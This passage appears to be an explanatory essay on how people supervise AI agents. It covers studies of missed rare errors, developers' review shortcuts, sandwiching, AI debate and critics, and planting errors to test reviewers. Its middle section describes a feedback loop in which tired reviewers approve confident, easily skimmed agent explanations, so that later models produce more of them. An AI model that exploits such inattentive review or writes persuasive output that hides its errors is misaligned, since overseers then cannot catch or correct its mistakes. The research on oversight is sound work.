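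Rarity alone makes things easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that when tools were rare, people could still distinguish pictures with tools from pictures without them equally well, but were more willing to answer "nothing there".

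Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty key presses. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the effect went away. Wolfe's group then found that the effect remained with harder pictures, even when people could correct themselves.

These percentages don't carry over to reading code, which differs from searching a picture, but they illustrate what could happen as agents improve. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and reviewers miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. Missed errors then fall from 16 to 3 per 1,000 pieces of work. The owner is much better off with the better agent, although her review catches fewer errors and each error the agent does make is nearly twice as likely to get past her.

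Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence that participants became complacent within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants who had already met a visible failure did no better than those who hadn't (40% against 39%). The result fits the older research but is too weak to show how quickly vigilance fades.

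### How experienced developers cope

People who supervise agents for a living have developed habits that save attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Nearly all of them used agents several times a week. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never do, agreeing a plan with it and splitting the work into small parts. They rarely watched it work.

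When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

Even an expert can end up reviewing AI work as a non-expert. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. Another developer felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, though different models often make the same mistakes.

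The developers took shortcuts partly because they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed other parts of the code. They also understood the code less well because they hadn't written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. One developer, whose code other teams depended on, still read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked for one large company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, so we can learn little from the interviews about how people supervise an agent that works all night.

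Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame inattentive review on how developers design agents. An agent produces plans, messages and tool results faster than anyone can read them, then interrupts the user to ask for permission. After many such requests, people approve without looking. Companies may then count the approvals as evidence of good work and train the next model on them. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed explanations, the next model will produce more of them, and its reviewers will have even less reason to look closely.

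The position paper presents this loop as a risk and does not measure it. The first half of the loop matches the interviews well. One of the paper's easier remedies is for reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence them. For example, the owner could work out a few refunds by hand before she opens the agent's report.

### Scoring non-experts against experts

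To test whether a form of help improves review, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the reviewer doesn't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called **sandwiching**. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then score the result. The tests that Bowkis and colleagues propose for AI-written alignment research follow the same pattern.

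In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version at Anthropic. People chatted with a model that was often wrong while answering either difficult exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story, which they had five minutes to consult. The study used answer keys in place of experts.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
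|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model clearly did better than people or the model alone. But each average covers only four people, because the team left out one person per task who had done much better than the rest without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which reviewers seldom do in practice, so they could learn when to trust the model.

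Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy raises the score without anyone detecting an error, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

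Recchia's team then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, and the model's initial answer was right on three of them. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting every initial answer.

People ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would score higher without catching any errors, so overall accuracy doesn't show how well people catch them. Even 72 is too high as a measure of their skill. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it, and they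 would have fewer chances to do this with a more consistent model.

#### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each judged 48 AI answers and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. The lists didn't help, as people with one were right 73% of the time and people without one 74%. Ten people who never saw the AI's answers also averaged 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert to something useful.

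After researching an AI's answer, people were more confident in it even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If an answer contains five true statements and one false one, a reader who confirms the five may feel that the whole answer is sound. Better presentation may not fix this, since people who used Microsoft's improved layered view also felt more confident when they missed an error.

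### Critics and debates

A reviewer who tends to look for confirmation may do better if something else looks for faults. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critics also help people find faults in code but sometimes invent problems. A non-expert can't easily dismiss an invented problem, so she should ask the critic for a test she can run herself. A shop owner can do little with "The discount logic may be inconsistent", but she can follow "Buy the £60 pan with 20% off, return it and look at the refund" and find out in a few minutes whether the problem is real.

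**Debate** extends this idea by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, expecting that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. In Recchia's first experiment, reading arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but it helped people when the model was wrong.

The largest recent test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In it, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, which is built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing claims in three short turns each, and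 the person chose between the claims.

| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, several judges voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many of the judges' false beliefs, while an AI that argued for only one answer, right or wrong, didn't help. But random guessing would have scored 50%, so a single judge who has read a debate is still a poor safeguard. Having judges vote worked better, but letting them talk to each other first didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

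People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy here than in the programming study. They were right in 61% of all debate judgements and in 75% of those they felt surest about, which made up 28% of the total. Perhaps hearing a case against one's view makes confidence more reliable, though the tasks differed in many other ways.

Some of the paper's results are better for AI judges than its title suggests. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that wasn't statistically significant, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Both were still far more accurate than the people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, also found that AI judges playing the part of particular kinds of people were more accurate than human judges (78.5% to 70.1%). Accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify using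 human judges for factual questions like these.

People may add more if they judge only some of the work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested nine kinds of AI help for human fact-checkers, including a one-turn debate. The model was more accurate than people when it was confident, whether or not they had help, but people were more accurate when it was unsure. Sending people only the unsure cases makes good use of their time, but it leaves the model's confident mistakes unreviewed.

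### Asking simple questions before the work starts

A non-expert who can't judge finished work may still be able to say what she wants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a request for a website into small topics and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. The user can answer "don't know" or "don't care", and earlier answers shape later questions. The system then writes a requirements document, and the researchers count how many of the user's real requirements the document contains.

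| Model writing the document | No questions | Open-ended chat | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement compares Gemini's score of 55.4% with the questions to its 35.9% with open-ended chat, which was worse than asking nothing. Compared with the better alternative for each model, the questions improved the score by about 33% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. These results also come from an AI model playing the user with the full list of requirements, whereas a real shop owner may not know her answer until she sees the question.

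The method is attractive mainly because, like TiCoder's questions about example results, it can bring up discounts when the owner hasn't thought of them. But even the best document left out a third of the requirements, so she would still need to test the finished system.

### Planting errors on purpose

A reviewer may approve everything because the work is excellent or because they have stopped looking. Planting known errors can show which. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the machine indicates that it was a test. The airport learns how often each screener catches planted threats, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

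The second effect may be as useful as the first. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep catching targets when they became rare again. Participants in the programming study also improved after seeing their results, which suggests that feedback helped them too.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in agents' work and giving reviewers a break, a new task or more training when they miss them. The results can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If a reviewer catches a share c of the planted errors and finds r real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

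r / c.

Suppose a programmer plants 20 errors in a test copy of the shop's software, and the reviewer finds 8 of them along with 6 real ones. Her catch rate c is then 0.4, so the estimate is 15 real errors, of which about 9 remain. This is rough, because with only 20 planted errors her true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. It also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, more than 9 remain.

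Planted errors can also show whether the view or the reviewer is at fault. The programmer could put the discount mistake into a correct copy of the refund system and produce a new summary, dashboard or test result. If the view doesn't change, the owner can't detect the error from it. If it changes and she still approves the work, she needs help recognising the error.

Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case the fake bomb was taped to the tester's back, and X-ray images could not have prepared screeners to find it there. Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the scores to judge staff, who would then work to raise their scores.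 The planted errors must also never reach the real system.

### Do reviewers lose the skill they need?

Bainbridge expected automation to weaken the skills that operators need when it fails. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and she warned that their successors would lack that experience. Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" for the same effect, which they think is happening with AI agents.

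Some direct evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before they began using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI use may explain part of the fall.

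People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In an experiment reported by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in 2026, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, while the others averaged 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

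The main objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second argument is weaker for skill loss than for attention, because an agent that improves quickly may also make some of the lost skills unnecessary.

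Losing a skill matters if someone still needs it to recognise or repair an error. Programmers, for instance, lost the habit of reading machine code with little harm. The shop owner could never read code, but she does need to know how much customers should get back, and she could lose that knowledge if she stops handling refunds herself. Working out a few refunds by hand each month would keep her in practice, and she could compare her answers with what the system paid.

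The programmer she hires, however, may become a worse judge of the three files she pays him to read if he spends years approving agents' code and seldom writes or repairs any. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that experts regularly do some of the work without AI. That takes time, and a business under pressure will be tempted to skip it, particularly while the agents are doing well.
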